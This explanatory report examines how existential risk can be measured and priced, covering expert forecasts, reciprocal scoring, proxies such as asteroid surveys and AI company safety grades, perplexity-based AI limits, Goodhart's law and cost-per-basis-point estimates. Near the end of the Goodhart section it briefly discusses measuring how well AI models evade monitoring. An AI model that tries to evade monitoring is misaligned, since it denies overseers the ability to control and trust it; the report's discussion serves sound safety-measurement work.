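The panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progresses rapidly. The tournament's experts had said 20% in 2022. The five-point difference does not show that the risk fell, because the tournament included experts on several dangers and did not tell them to assume anything about AI.

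A consistent panel would still give lower figures as the forecast's end date approached. Suppose the 6% risk of extinction by 2100 was spread evenly over the 78 years from the end of 2022, at about 0.08% a year. By the end of 2026, the remaining risk would be 5.7%. The forecast would have dropped by 0.3 percentage points although no year had become safer. Asking about the next fifty years in every survey avoids this problem.

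### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasters normally improve by finding out when they were wrong. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who gave a 90% chance to an event that occurred scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 until that year, and if extinction happens, nobody will be alive to score it.

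In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and assigns them at random to two teams. Each team studies the question and predicts the other team's median answer. The organiser can score both teams as soon as they have answered.

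This can reward honesty, though it might seem to reward only conformity. Suppose one team concludes that the risk is 2%. It knows that the other team is equally skilled and has read the same evidence, but doesn't know that team's answer. Its best prediction of that answer is also 2%, so it would lose points by reporting 5% to attract attention. If every team reasons this way, giving their best estimates is an equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by being the only one to do something else.

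There are other equilibria, such as both teams repeating Ord's famous estimate of one in six, which would earn them perfect scores without any thought. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. A team with private evidence also has a reason to ignore it. If it believes the risk is 8% because of an unpublished discovery, but expects the other team to say 2%, it will score best by saying 2%.

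The proposal includes a test using questions that will resolve within a few years. Forecasters predict both the event and the other team's answer, and organisers later check whether people who predicted one accurately also predicted the other accurately. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would trust the method only where it reduces random variation or bias, or helps to predict real events. They report that the two kinds of accuracy are highly correlated in the short run, which supports using reciprocal scores to encourage effort and give quick feedback. However, a high reciprocal score cannot show that a forecast about 2100 is right, because two teams that both forecast 1% will score perfectly even if the evidence supports 10%.

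The tournament used a version of reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, judging participants by how well they predicted others' views. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk, which some readers took as support for the lower figures. But superforecasters led because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and often discuss forecasts together, so they may simply know one another's opinions well.

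Questions that ask panellists to predict what others would say are also easy to misreport. The institute had to revise its first LEAP report because it had misdescribed the results of one such question.

### Conditional forecasts

An organisation that promotes a treaty needs to know how much the treaty would change the risk. It can ask forecasters for the risk of catastrophe if the treaty passes and the risk if it does not. LEAP's ninth survey used conditional forecasts like these for the speed of AI progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. In their explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves less time to adapt.

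The difference between the two forecasts can be a badly wrong estimate of the policy's effect, because whether a policy passes may itself be evidence about the danger. In the following invented example, the world is equally likely to be in great danger or in little danger, and a treaty halves the risk in both cases. Governments are much more likely to pass the treaty if the danger is great.

| | Great danger | Little danger |
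|---|---|---|
| Risk without the treaty | 10% | 1% |
| Risk with the treaty | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the treaty passes | 80% | 20% |

If the treaty passes, there is an 80% chance that the world is in great danger, so the risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 4.1%. If it fails, that chance is 20%, so the risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. Both forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes the treaty look harmful even though it halves the risk. Greaves's distinction between conditioning and imaging applies here too, because a treaty's passing can be evidence of higher risk without increasing that risk.

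One remedy is to ask forecasters to imagine that a lottery decides whether the treaty passes. The lottery's result is no evidence about the danger, so the forecasts become 2.75% with the treaty and 5.5% without it. The difference of 275 basis points is the treaty's real effect. Forecasters may still find it hard to imagine this consistently, and we can only observe what happens in one of the two cases.

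The policy also needs an exact description. LEAP's experts gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. This did not count as such a restriction because the company had already released the models. A forecast of the risk "if governments restrict AI" would be hard to interpret unless forecasters were told in advance whether cases like this count.

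### The size of one organisation's effect

Suppose that removing a basis point of existential risk costs $100 million, a figure assumed only for the arithmetic. An organisation that spends $10 million then removes a tenth of a basis point, or 0.001 percentage points. The forecasts of the tournament's two groups for extinction by 2100 differed by 500 basis points, which is 5,000 times as much. If the annual risk is 0.08%, a forecast for 2100 would fall by as much as the organisation reduced the risk in about five days, because less time would remain before 2100.

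A larger survey would not solve this. If individual answers typically vary by ten percentage points around their average, the random error in the average is about 10/√*n* percentage points for *n* forecasters. With a hundred forecasters, it is about one percentage point. Reducing it to 0.001 percentage points would take about a hundred million forecasters, and any bias they shared would remain.

The estimate can also change for reasons unrelated to the organisation's work. In a simplified version of LEAP's scenarios, AI progress is either slow, with a 2% risk of an AI-related catastrophe, or rapid, with a 10% risk. If the chance of rapid progress rises from 20% to 50%, the overall risk rises from 3.6% to 6%. An organisation that had cut the risk by a tenth of a basis point in the meantime would have met its goal, but the estimate would still have risen, to 6% instead of 6.001%. An organisation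 that achieved nothing could cite falling forecasts as evidence of success after a peace agreement it had no part in.

Forecasts may also rise because people have thought of a danger that was there all along. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. Forecasters can't give a separate probability to any particular catastrophe in the last group. The paper proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and another, independent team estimate the probability and cost of each, as insurers do. The US government already asks insurers to calculate their losses from an imaginary radioactive bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

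Jones's economic model separates the level of risk from the effect of spending on it. If *s* is the share of national income worth spending to reduce the risk from AI, then

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones starts with an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a remaining life worth 180 years of average consumption. These give 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so it would be worth spending about 1.8% of national income. If the risk were ten times higher and spending a tenth as effective, the answer would be the same. Surveys supply figures for the risk, but Jones had to assume the effectiveness.

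Forecasters can be more useful if an organisation asks them directly how much its work would reduce risk. Suppose superforecasters and experts both judge that a project would cut the risk of extinction by a thousandth of its current level. The project then removes 0.1 basis points if the risk is 1%, and 0.6 if it is 6%. The groups' disagreement about the level of risk changes the project's estimated value only sixfold, and would not affect its rank against another project that reduces the same risk. Their shared estimate of a thousandth could still be wrong, and would need to be supported by evidence about how the project works.

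Comparing projects on different dangers requires only the ratio between the risks. The tournament's superforecasters and experts nearly agreed on the ratio between AI and nuclear war. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.074% from nuclear war and about five times that from AI. The experts' medians, 0.55% and 3%, give almost the same ratio. But superforecasters also thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, whereas Ord considers engineered pandemics over thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Ord's figures also cover unrecoverable collapse, though that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. An organisation deciding between biosecurity and nuclear disarmament would have to examine the reasons behind the two estimates, since no record of past extinctions supports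 either one.

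## Which observable indicators can stand in for the risk?

Forecasts of existential risk are too rough to register one organisation's work, so an organisation may prefer to track an observable proxy. A useful proxy has to meet four conditions:

1. It has a known link to the risk, so that somebody can estimate how much a change in the proxy matters.
2. It moves when the risk really changes, and soon enough to affect decisions.
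3. People can't easily improve the figure without reducing the risk.
4. People agree on which direction is better.

A proxy that is hard to game may be too broad to be useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing power that AI companies use to make their systems more capable. They need a definition of this work that companies cannot evade by relabelling it. Counting everything a company does would best prevent evasion, but it would also restrict safety research, so they propose a narrower and more complicated definition.

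### Asteroids

In 1998, NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre across within ten years. An asteroid of that size could fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. The search took slightly longer than planned, but by 2011 astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981, or 93%, at a cost of roughly $70 million.

Astronomers can estimate how many large asteroids exist by checking how often their telescopes pick up ones already in their catalogue. If 93 of every 100 large asteroids found in a new survey are already catalogued, the catalogue is probably about 93% complete. The true share may be a little lower, because telescopes tend to miss the same dark or distant objects each time.

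In *The Precipice*, Ord turns counts like these into probabilities. He puts the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across hits Earth in an average century at about 1 in 6,000. Astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids, and none of those will hit Earth in the next hundred years. The risk for the next century therefore comes only from the undiscovered 5%, which makes it 0.05 × 1/6,000, or 1 in 120,000. Astronomers have found over 99% of asteroids more than ten kilometres across, which lowers the chance of a hit from 1 in 1.5 million to less than 1 in 150 million.

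Finding the smaller asteroids lowered the estimated chance of an impact by about 1.6 basis points, at a cost of very roughly $45 million per basis point. It lowered existential risk by much less, because humanity would probably survive most impacts of this size.

The search lowered the estimated probability of an impact without changing any asteroid's path, and it could have raised the estimate instead. In February 2025, the estimated chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, then dropped to almost zero within days as astronomers measured its orbit more precisely. Finding an asteroid makes people safer only if they can do something about one that is on course to hit. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. A one-kilometre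 asteroid would be over 200 times heavier, so deflecting it would take many years of warning or a much more powerful method.

The share of large asteroids found is about as good a proxy as anyone has for an existential risk. Astronomers know roughly how many there are and understand orbital physics well enough to predict most of their paths a century ahead. Searching for asteroids also doesn't change their paths. The proxy works less well for comets from the outer solar system, because nobody has a good count of them and there may be only months of warning before an impact.

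### Pandemics

Health agencies increasingly measure how quickly they notice an outbreak. Under the 7-1-7 target, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the authorities within one more day, and complete the first steps of its response within another seven. The benefit of earlier detection is easy to calculate for a disease that spreads steadily. If infections double every three days, detecting the outbreak nine days earlier means an eighth as many people have been infected when the response begins.

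The speed of outbreak detection has a weaker link to existential risk, because most recorded outbreaks are of familiar diseases such as measles and cholera. A country can get quicker at spotting cholera without getting better at spotting an engineered virus that causes no symptoms for months. Officials can also make detection look faster by recording a later start date for an outbreak.

Sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample, could detect a virus that doctors have never seen. Laboratories can sequence everything in a city's sewage and look for any genetic material that is multiplying quickly. The most useful measure of such a monitoring system is the share of the population that would be infected before it raised an alarm. An organisation could test this by adding harmless genetic material to samples without warning the laboratory, so that the test measures how well the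 system copes with an unknown threat.

The number of genomes that laboratories publish is a worse measure, because publishing a genome can raise the risk as well as lower it. In 2005, for example, researchers published the complete genome of the 1918 influenza virus. This helps people who are studying vaccines, but it could also help somebody recreate the virus.

Broader measures of preparedness have had mixed results. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second of 195 countries. Both then had high COVID-19 death rates for rich countries. Some later analyses found that countries with higher scores did have fewer deaths, after adjusting for the age of each population and for unreported deaths. Even so, the index did not account for how leaders would act, and a country with excellent laboratories can still respond badly if its leaders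 ignore them.

### Nuclear war

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by over 80%, from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,200 at the start of 2025, but this does not show that the risk of an existential catastrophe fell by the same proportion. If smoke from 2,000 nuclear explosions were enough to cause the worst possible famine, the cuts would not have changed how bad the worst war could be, because both stockpiles are well above that number.

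Warhead numbers are also a poor guide to how likely a war is. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. A count of warheads would not have shown how dangerous that night was. The number of false alarms would be more closely linked to the risk, but governments keep many false alarms secret, and a rise in the recorded number might only mean that governments had become more open.

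Countries can also lower their official count under a treaty without reducing their weapons. New START, the last treaty that limited long-range American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry twenty nuclear cruise missiles. Inspections had already stopped when the treaty expired in February 2026, so outsiders now have less evidence for their estimates.

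Not everyone agrees that having fewer warheads is better. Supporters of nuclear deterrence argue that a country needs enough of them to strike back after a surprise attack, because otherwise an enemy might be tempted to attack first.

The Doomsday Clock is a much broader indicator. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, introduced it in 1947 to represent how close humanity is to destroying itself. A board of experts on nuclear weapons, climate change and other technologies now sets the time each year after consulting advisers who include Nobel laureates. In January 2026 they moved it from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been.

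The experts who set the Doomsday Clock use judgement, not a formula, and the time does not correspond to any probability. In 1991 the clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight, twelve times as far away as in 2026, but this does not mean that the experts think the risk has grown twelvefold. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who designed the clock, chose the original setting of seven minutes because she thought it looked good.

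The clock also reacts slowly. It stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and moved back to twelve the next year, after a treaty banned most nuclear tests. The *Bulletin* can reasonably answer that it wants to show lasting trends, and that a crisis may be over before a board can meet. But a charity working on arms control could not use the clock to judge its progress. The clock now covers several dangers, so progress on nuclear weapons might not move it if climate change or AI became more worrying. Because the *Bulletin* also uses the clock to warn the public, its experts may be reluctant to move it back.

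### Grading AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and current harms. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and the companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded each company in every area. The published scores are averages on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

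| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Only four of the 37 indicators in the 2026 AI Safety Index cover existential safety, the area closest to existential risk. The overall grade also reflects matters such as a company's military work, on which people who agree about existential risk might disagree. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

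Small changes in the grades are hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators, so a different panel could have graded the same evidence differently.

The larger problem is that the grades measure what companies do about the risk, not how large the risk is. A company could raise its grade from D to C while building far more dangerous systems than before. If the danger grew by more than its precautions improved, its grade would rise even though the risk had increased.

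Companies can also earn credit for written policies. The institute lists publishing a safety framework among the changes that would raise companies' scores "with relatively modest effort". Five companies published or updated fuller frameworks before the 2026 edition. The experts found that some of these lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions. They also found that four of the five companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems became too dangerous.

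The experts noticed all this and could mark the companies down for it, whereas a simple count of published frameworks would have missed it. The Future of Life Institute openly intends the grades to put pressure on companies' reputations. The grades may reduce the risk by changing what companies do, even though they are a poor measure of it.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

A dispute in late 2026 shows how hard it is to find even one good number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies use perplexity to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. Pachocki is the chief scientist of OpenAI. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *pₙ*, then

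loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*)/*n*

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice between four equally likely words. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions, and models that predict text better tend to be better at other tasks.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI may become compared with people in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". They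 did not propose a first limit or name anyone to check that companies kept to it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that it misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well, and this can greatly improve its abilities without changing the pretraining loss. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has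 sped up* gives public scores for the same models, and they show nearly the same pattern:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that a limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

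Perplexity would also have registered very little of the progress over a longer period, one of the fastest in the history of AI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Over that time, the score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 to 152. Perplexity has become more informative since then, because OpenAI's pretraining has started to improve quickly again.

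The second drawback is that companies can change the number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's argument, explains that the figure depends partly on the training setup and the test format. Companies also measure loss on their own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of two companies' curves but not their heights. The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

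These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, though Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. A flawed limit could still slow AI down. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the capabilities index rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. If the leading companies' models followed the same pattern, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the result would carry over exactly, because companies under a limit would put more effort into everything it did not cover.

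Perplexity is also an indirect measure of existential risk, because it stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for danger. A less capable system that people could not monitor and control might be more dangerous than a very capable one that they could. Altman and Brockman partly allow for this, since they would relax the limits as safety methods improve.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. Goodhart's law now usually refers to the more general claim that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens.

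Regressional Goodhart comes from chance. Suppose a foundation looks for the country that detects outbreaks fastest, so that others can copy its methods. The average country takes 20 days, and the fastest took six. If half of the variation between countries comes from the quality of their systems and half from luck, such as an unusually alert doctor, the foundation should expect the fastest country to take about 13 days next time, because the country with the best score was probably also lucky. A faster time still suggests a better system, but the winner's time exaggerates how good its system is, even though nobody has cheated.

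Extremal Goodhart happens when a pattern that holds over the usual range fails outside it. Cutting each nuclear power's stockpile from 10,000 warheads to 5,000 probably makes the world safer. But if every country agreed to have none, one that secretly kept 20 could threaten all the others. Those 20 would hardly matter if everyone had thousands. An organisation that assumed each further cut was as good as the last might push for disarmament without first making sure inspectors could detect cheating.

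In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Countries that sequence many virus samples often control outbreaks well, partly because they have good hospitals and well-funded health agencies. A donor who sees this might buy sequencing machines for a country with few clinics. The country would sequence more samples, but its outbreaks would last just as long if nobody could treat patients or trace their contacts.

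Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who wants a good score more than they want the goal. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. Because −ln 0 is infinite, its loss and perplexity are too. By that measure it is the worst possible model, yet it could be extremely capable. An inspector would catch a company that tried something this crude, but the company might find subtler methods that the inspector would miss.

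The four forms need different remedies. More data reduces the effect of luck, while experiments can show whether changing a proxy changes the outcome. To stop people from gaming a measure, an organisation can use outside inspectors and keep some of its tests secret. Kaplan suggests placing independent auditors inside AI companies. He would replace a single limit on loss with three measures: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

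Three measures are harder to game than one, but someone has to decide how to combine them. Suppose a new model scores ten points higher on general capability than the last one, but is caught twice as often when it tries to evade monitoring. Whether the risk has risen or fallen depends on how much each change affects it, and no one has yet measured that for AI as astronomers can for asteroids.

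## How much risk does an organisation remove, and at what cost?

The search for near-Earth asteroids cost roughly $45 million for each basis point it took off the estimated chance of an impact. Anyone can repeat this calculation because astronomers know the odds before and after the search. People who fund AI safety research or campaigns for treaties don't know the odds of the risks they target, either before or after the work. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026) reviews ten ways of estimating what such work achieves. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, wrote the review for SoGive, which advises donors, some years before he posted it.

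### Ten ways of estimating the effect

| Method | Feasible? | Recommended? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Impossible | No | Nobody can run several copies of the world and treat only some of them |
| Shapley values, which divide credit among contributors | "Even more impossible" | No | They need a separate world for each combination of contributors |
| Natural experiments | Unlikely | No | Samples are small, and few organisations have randomised anything |
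| Direct estimates of the risk removed | With effort | Maybe | They put all projects on one scale, but the numbers are very speculative |
| Relative values | Yes | Maybe | They record people's intuitions, but slowly and opaquely |
| Intermediate outputs | Yes | Yes | Papers or mentoring can stand in for impact if they rise roughly in line with it |
| Sanity checks and thresholds | Yes | Yes | They can settle whether to fund a project without an exact estimate |
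| Other funders' choices | Yes | Not really | Other funders have their own constraints and beliefs |
| Expert intuition | Yes | In moderation | It depends on individual judgement, but little exists to replace it |
| Scoring rubrics | Yes | No | A project with twice the points is not twice as good |

Sempere keeps trials and Shapley values as ideals for the other methods to approximate. An evaluator can approximate them very roughly by lowering an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps the result depended on.

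It is more realistic to test an organisation's effect on outcomes short of catastrophe. A training fellowship could compare the applicants it only just accepted with those it only just rejected, since the two groups were nearly equal when they applied. But if 12 of 20 accepted applicants in this comparison went on to work in the field, against 8 of 20 rejected ones, chance could easily explain the difference. Even a real difference would show only an effect on careers, not on existential risk.

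A direct estimate assigns a probability to each step in a project's path to impact. For example, a hypothetical group spends $3 million promoting a law on laboratory safety. The law has a 10% chance of passing, and regulators then have a 20% chance of enforcing it. Enforcement would cut a 3% risk from pandemics by a hundredth, or three basis points. The group therefore removes 0.1 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.06 basis points in expectation, at $50 million per basis point. If all three inputs are three times too high, the true cost is $1.35 billion per basis point. Sempere observes that multiplying several wide ranges often gives a narrower one. The result is narrower than the range from the best case to the worst, because independent errors partly cancel, but wider than the range for any single input. Three independent errors of about threefold typically produce a combined error of nearly sevenfold.

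Counting outputs avoids some of this guesswork, but only if the outputs are of the same kind. To decide how many good research papers are worth one meeting with a minister, an evaluator needs either a direct estimate of risk or a survey of relative values.

Sempere first wanted to use the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many AI safety grants, as a benchmark. He gave this up partly because the fund spent only about an hour on each grant, and partly because its results vary so much from year to year. Funders who copy one another can all decline a good project because each thinks the others know something it doesn't. Funders can also delay on purpose. If two funders both like project A best, one can wait for the other to pay for it, then spend its own money on its second choice.

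### Three meanings of a price

People can use a price per basis point to answer three different questions, and Sempere thinks they have overvalued projects by confusing these questions.

One way to price a basis point of risk reduction is by the value of the lives it saves. A basis point is equivalent to 800,000 present lives. If each person has 40 years left and each year is worth $50,000 to $100,000, the range Sempere suggests, a basis point is worth $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion.

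It can also be the price at which reducing risk does as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. These charities save a life for about $5,000, so if only people now alive count, the matching price is 800,000 × $5,000 = $4 billion. A donor choosing between funding malaria prevention and existential risk reduction needs this figure.

A donor who has decided to fund existential risk reduction needs to know the lowest price at which they can buy it. Sempere compares this to buying headphones. He once worked out that a good pair was worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in better mental health and productivity, but he could buy an excellent pair for under $500, so paying $6,000 would have been foolish.

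Suppose a foundation has $1 billion and could fund a project that reduces existential risk at $2 billion per basis point. The value of the lives the project would be expected to save is about a thousand times its cost, and it is twice as cost-effective as distributing bed nets. But if another project could use the full $1 billion to reduce risk at $100 million per basis point, the foundation would remove ten basis points of risk by funding that one, compared with half a basis point by funding the first.

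The matching price is useless as a spending limit once future people are included. SoGive calculated that if extinction would prevent 5 × 10⁵⁵ lives, and saving a life is worth £5,000, reducing extinction risk by one basis point is worth £2.5 × 10⁵⁵. That is far more than all the money in the world, which is probably less than £10¹⁴.

### The published prices

The table sorts the main estimates by the question they answer. Linch opened the 2021 discussion of what effective altruists should pay for a basis point, and Khorton took part in it. Open Philanthropy is a large foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that compares ways of doing good.

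| Question | Estimate by | Year | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would match global health charities? | Khorton | 2021 | $3.5 billion |
| | SoGive, present people only | 2022 or later | £4 billion |
| | Open Philanthropy | 2021 | $20 billion |
| | Sempere, with some weight on future people | 2021 | Over $70 billion |
| What would be ten times as good as malaria nets? | Rethink Priorities | 2023 | $667 million |
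| What should a funder of risk reduction pay? | Linch | 2021 | $100 million to $1 billion |
| | SoGive, tentatively | 2022 or later | £750 million |
| | Sempere, floor | Posted 2026 | $5.4 million |
| | Sempere, AI safety research | Posted 2026 | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
| | Sempere, ceiling | Posted 2026 | About $3 billion |

Open Philanthropy's figure of $20 billion per basis point of risk removed comes from valuing a saved world at $200 trillion and dividing by 10,000. Sempere points out that the foundation wanted a threshold at which spending would beat global health, so someone could accept the figure and still expect to find much cheaper ways to reduce risk. The foundation meant the figure to be conservative and thought its AI grants did better. At that threshold, saving a present life costs $25,000, five times as much as saving one with malaria nets, so the spending beats global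 health only for people who also give weight to future generations.

The estimates are less independent than they look in a list. Linch's range began as a gut feeling about the available grants. SoGive took its £750 million from the median of several answers to Linch's question, and another participant, Thomas Kwa, worked backwards from Linch's figures to get his own. Someone else reached $34–340 million by assuming that the Long-Term Future Fund's grants were 10 to 100 times as good as global health grants, which is close to assuming the answer.

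### Sempere's floor, benchmark and ceiling

Sempere divides the total money available by the total risk to get the least that funders should be willing to pay per basis point. He guesses that people who want to reduce existential risk have between $3 billion and $15 billion, and that the risk over the next century or so is between 7% and 30%. Spending all of that money to bring the risk to zero would be a very good outcome, so they should be willing to pay at least the average price this implies. With $9 billion and a risk of 18%, that price is $9 billion / 1,800 = $5 million per basis point. His simulation gives an average of $5.4 million, with a range from $1.5 million to $13.2 million. He would enthusiastically fund anything cheaper than this. The figure is a minimum because some of the risk may be impossible to remove at any price, which would leave more money for each basis point that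 people can remove.

For the ceiling, Sempere imagines a "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. The middle of those ranges gives about $32 trillion, or roughly $3 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. If a project costs more than that per basis point, it could not solve its problem even with all the resources humanity could plausibly give it. Sempere admits that a limit based on what civilisation could spend does not strictly apply to a small donor, but he would still use it to discard projects early.

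Between these lies a benchmark, the cost of training and employing more AI safety researchers. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, uses cash transfers to poor families in a similar way, as an option that can absorb a lot of money and that other charities have to beat. Sempere multiplies the number of people in AI safety by their annual cost and their average years of work so far, then divides by the risk they have removed:

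| Input | Sempere's range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk removed so far | 0.01 to 2 percentage points | 200 |
| People in the field | 300 to 10,000 | 33 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 to $150,000 | 2.1 |
| Average years worked so far | 3 to 7 | 2.3 |

The amount of risk the field has removed is the input that matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Sempere judged that the reduction is not completely insignificant and is definitely below 5%, and 2% seemed to him a reasonable upper bound. If 1,100 people have each worked in the field for five years at $100,000 a year, the field has cost $550 million. That is $2.75 million per basis point (0.01 percentage points) if it has removed two percentage points of risk, and $550 million per basis point if it has removed a single basis point. SoGive's editors suspected that the field had removed more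 risk than Sempere allowed, with fewer people and shorter careers, which would lower the cost per basis point. They also suspected that each person cost more, which would raise it. None of these figures account for the possibility that the field has increased the risk.

The choice of average also matters. In Sempere's simulation, the median price for AI safety research is $26.7 million per basis point, but the mean is $94 billion, far above his own ceiling, because the price is enormous in a few simulated cases where the field achieved almost nothing. The mean price is misleading because expected value depends on basis points per dollar. Suppose a basis point is equally likely to cost $1 million or $1 billion. The mean price is about $500 million, yet $10 million would buy either ten basis points or a hundredth of one, which is about five on average, at $2 million each. Sempere's simulation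 gives a mean of 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or $7.4 million for each expected basis point.

His lowest and highest thresholds also mix means and medians. The lowest, $5.4 million, is a mean (the median is $4.2 million), while the highest, $3 billion, is a median (the mean is $6.6 billion). The gap between mean and median is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, but anyone comparing a project with these thresholds should use the same kind of average throughout.

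### Rethink Priorities' comparisons

Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model is software for comparing spending on existential risk, global health and animal welfare. Sempere reports that its default settings include a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8–20 billion, which he converts to $1.6–4 million per basis point. This conversion is wrong, because a reduction of 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points. The cost per basis point is therefore between $133 million ($8 billion / 60) and $333 million ($20 billion / 60), about 83 times what he states. By his figures, the project would cost less than the floor and deserve enthusiastic funding, but the correct cost is at least 25 times the floor.

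Neither version is evidence about a real project. In the discussion of *Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, a user noticed that a project to prevent natural disasters came out about as cost-effective as two AI projects, although natural disasters are very unlikely to cause extinction. A team member replied that people should put "very little trust in the default parameters", because the researchers had struggled to agree on them. Much of the natural-disaster project's value came from preventing smaller disasters over the next thousand years.

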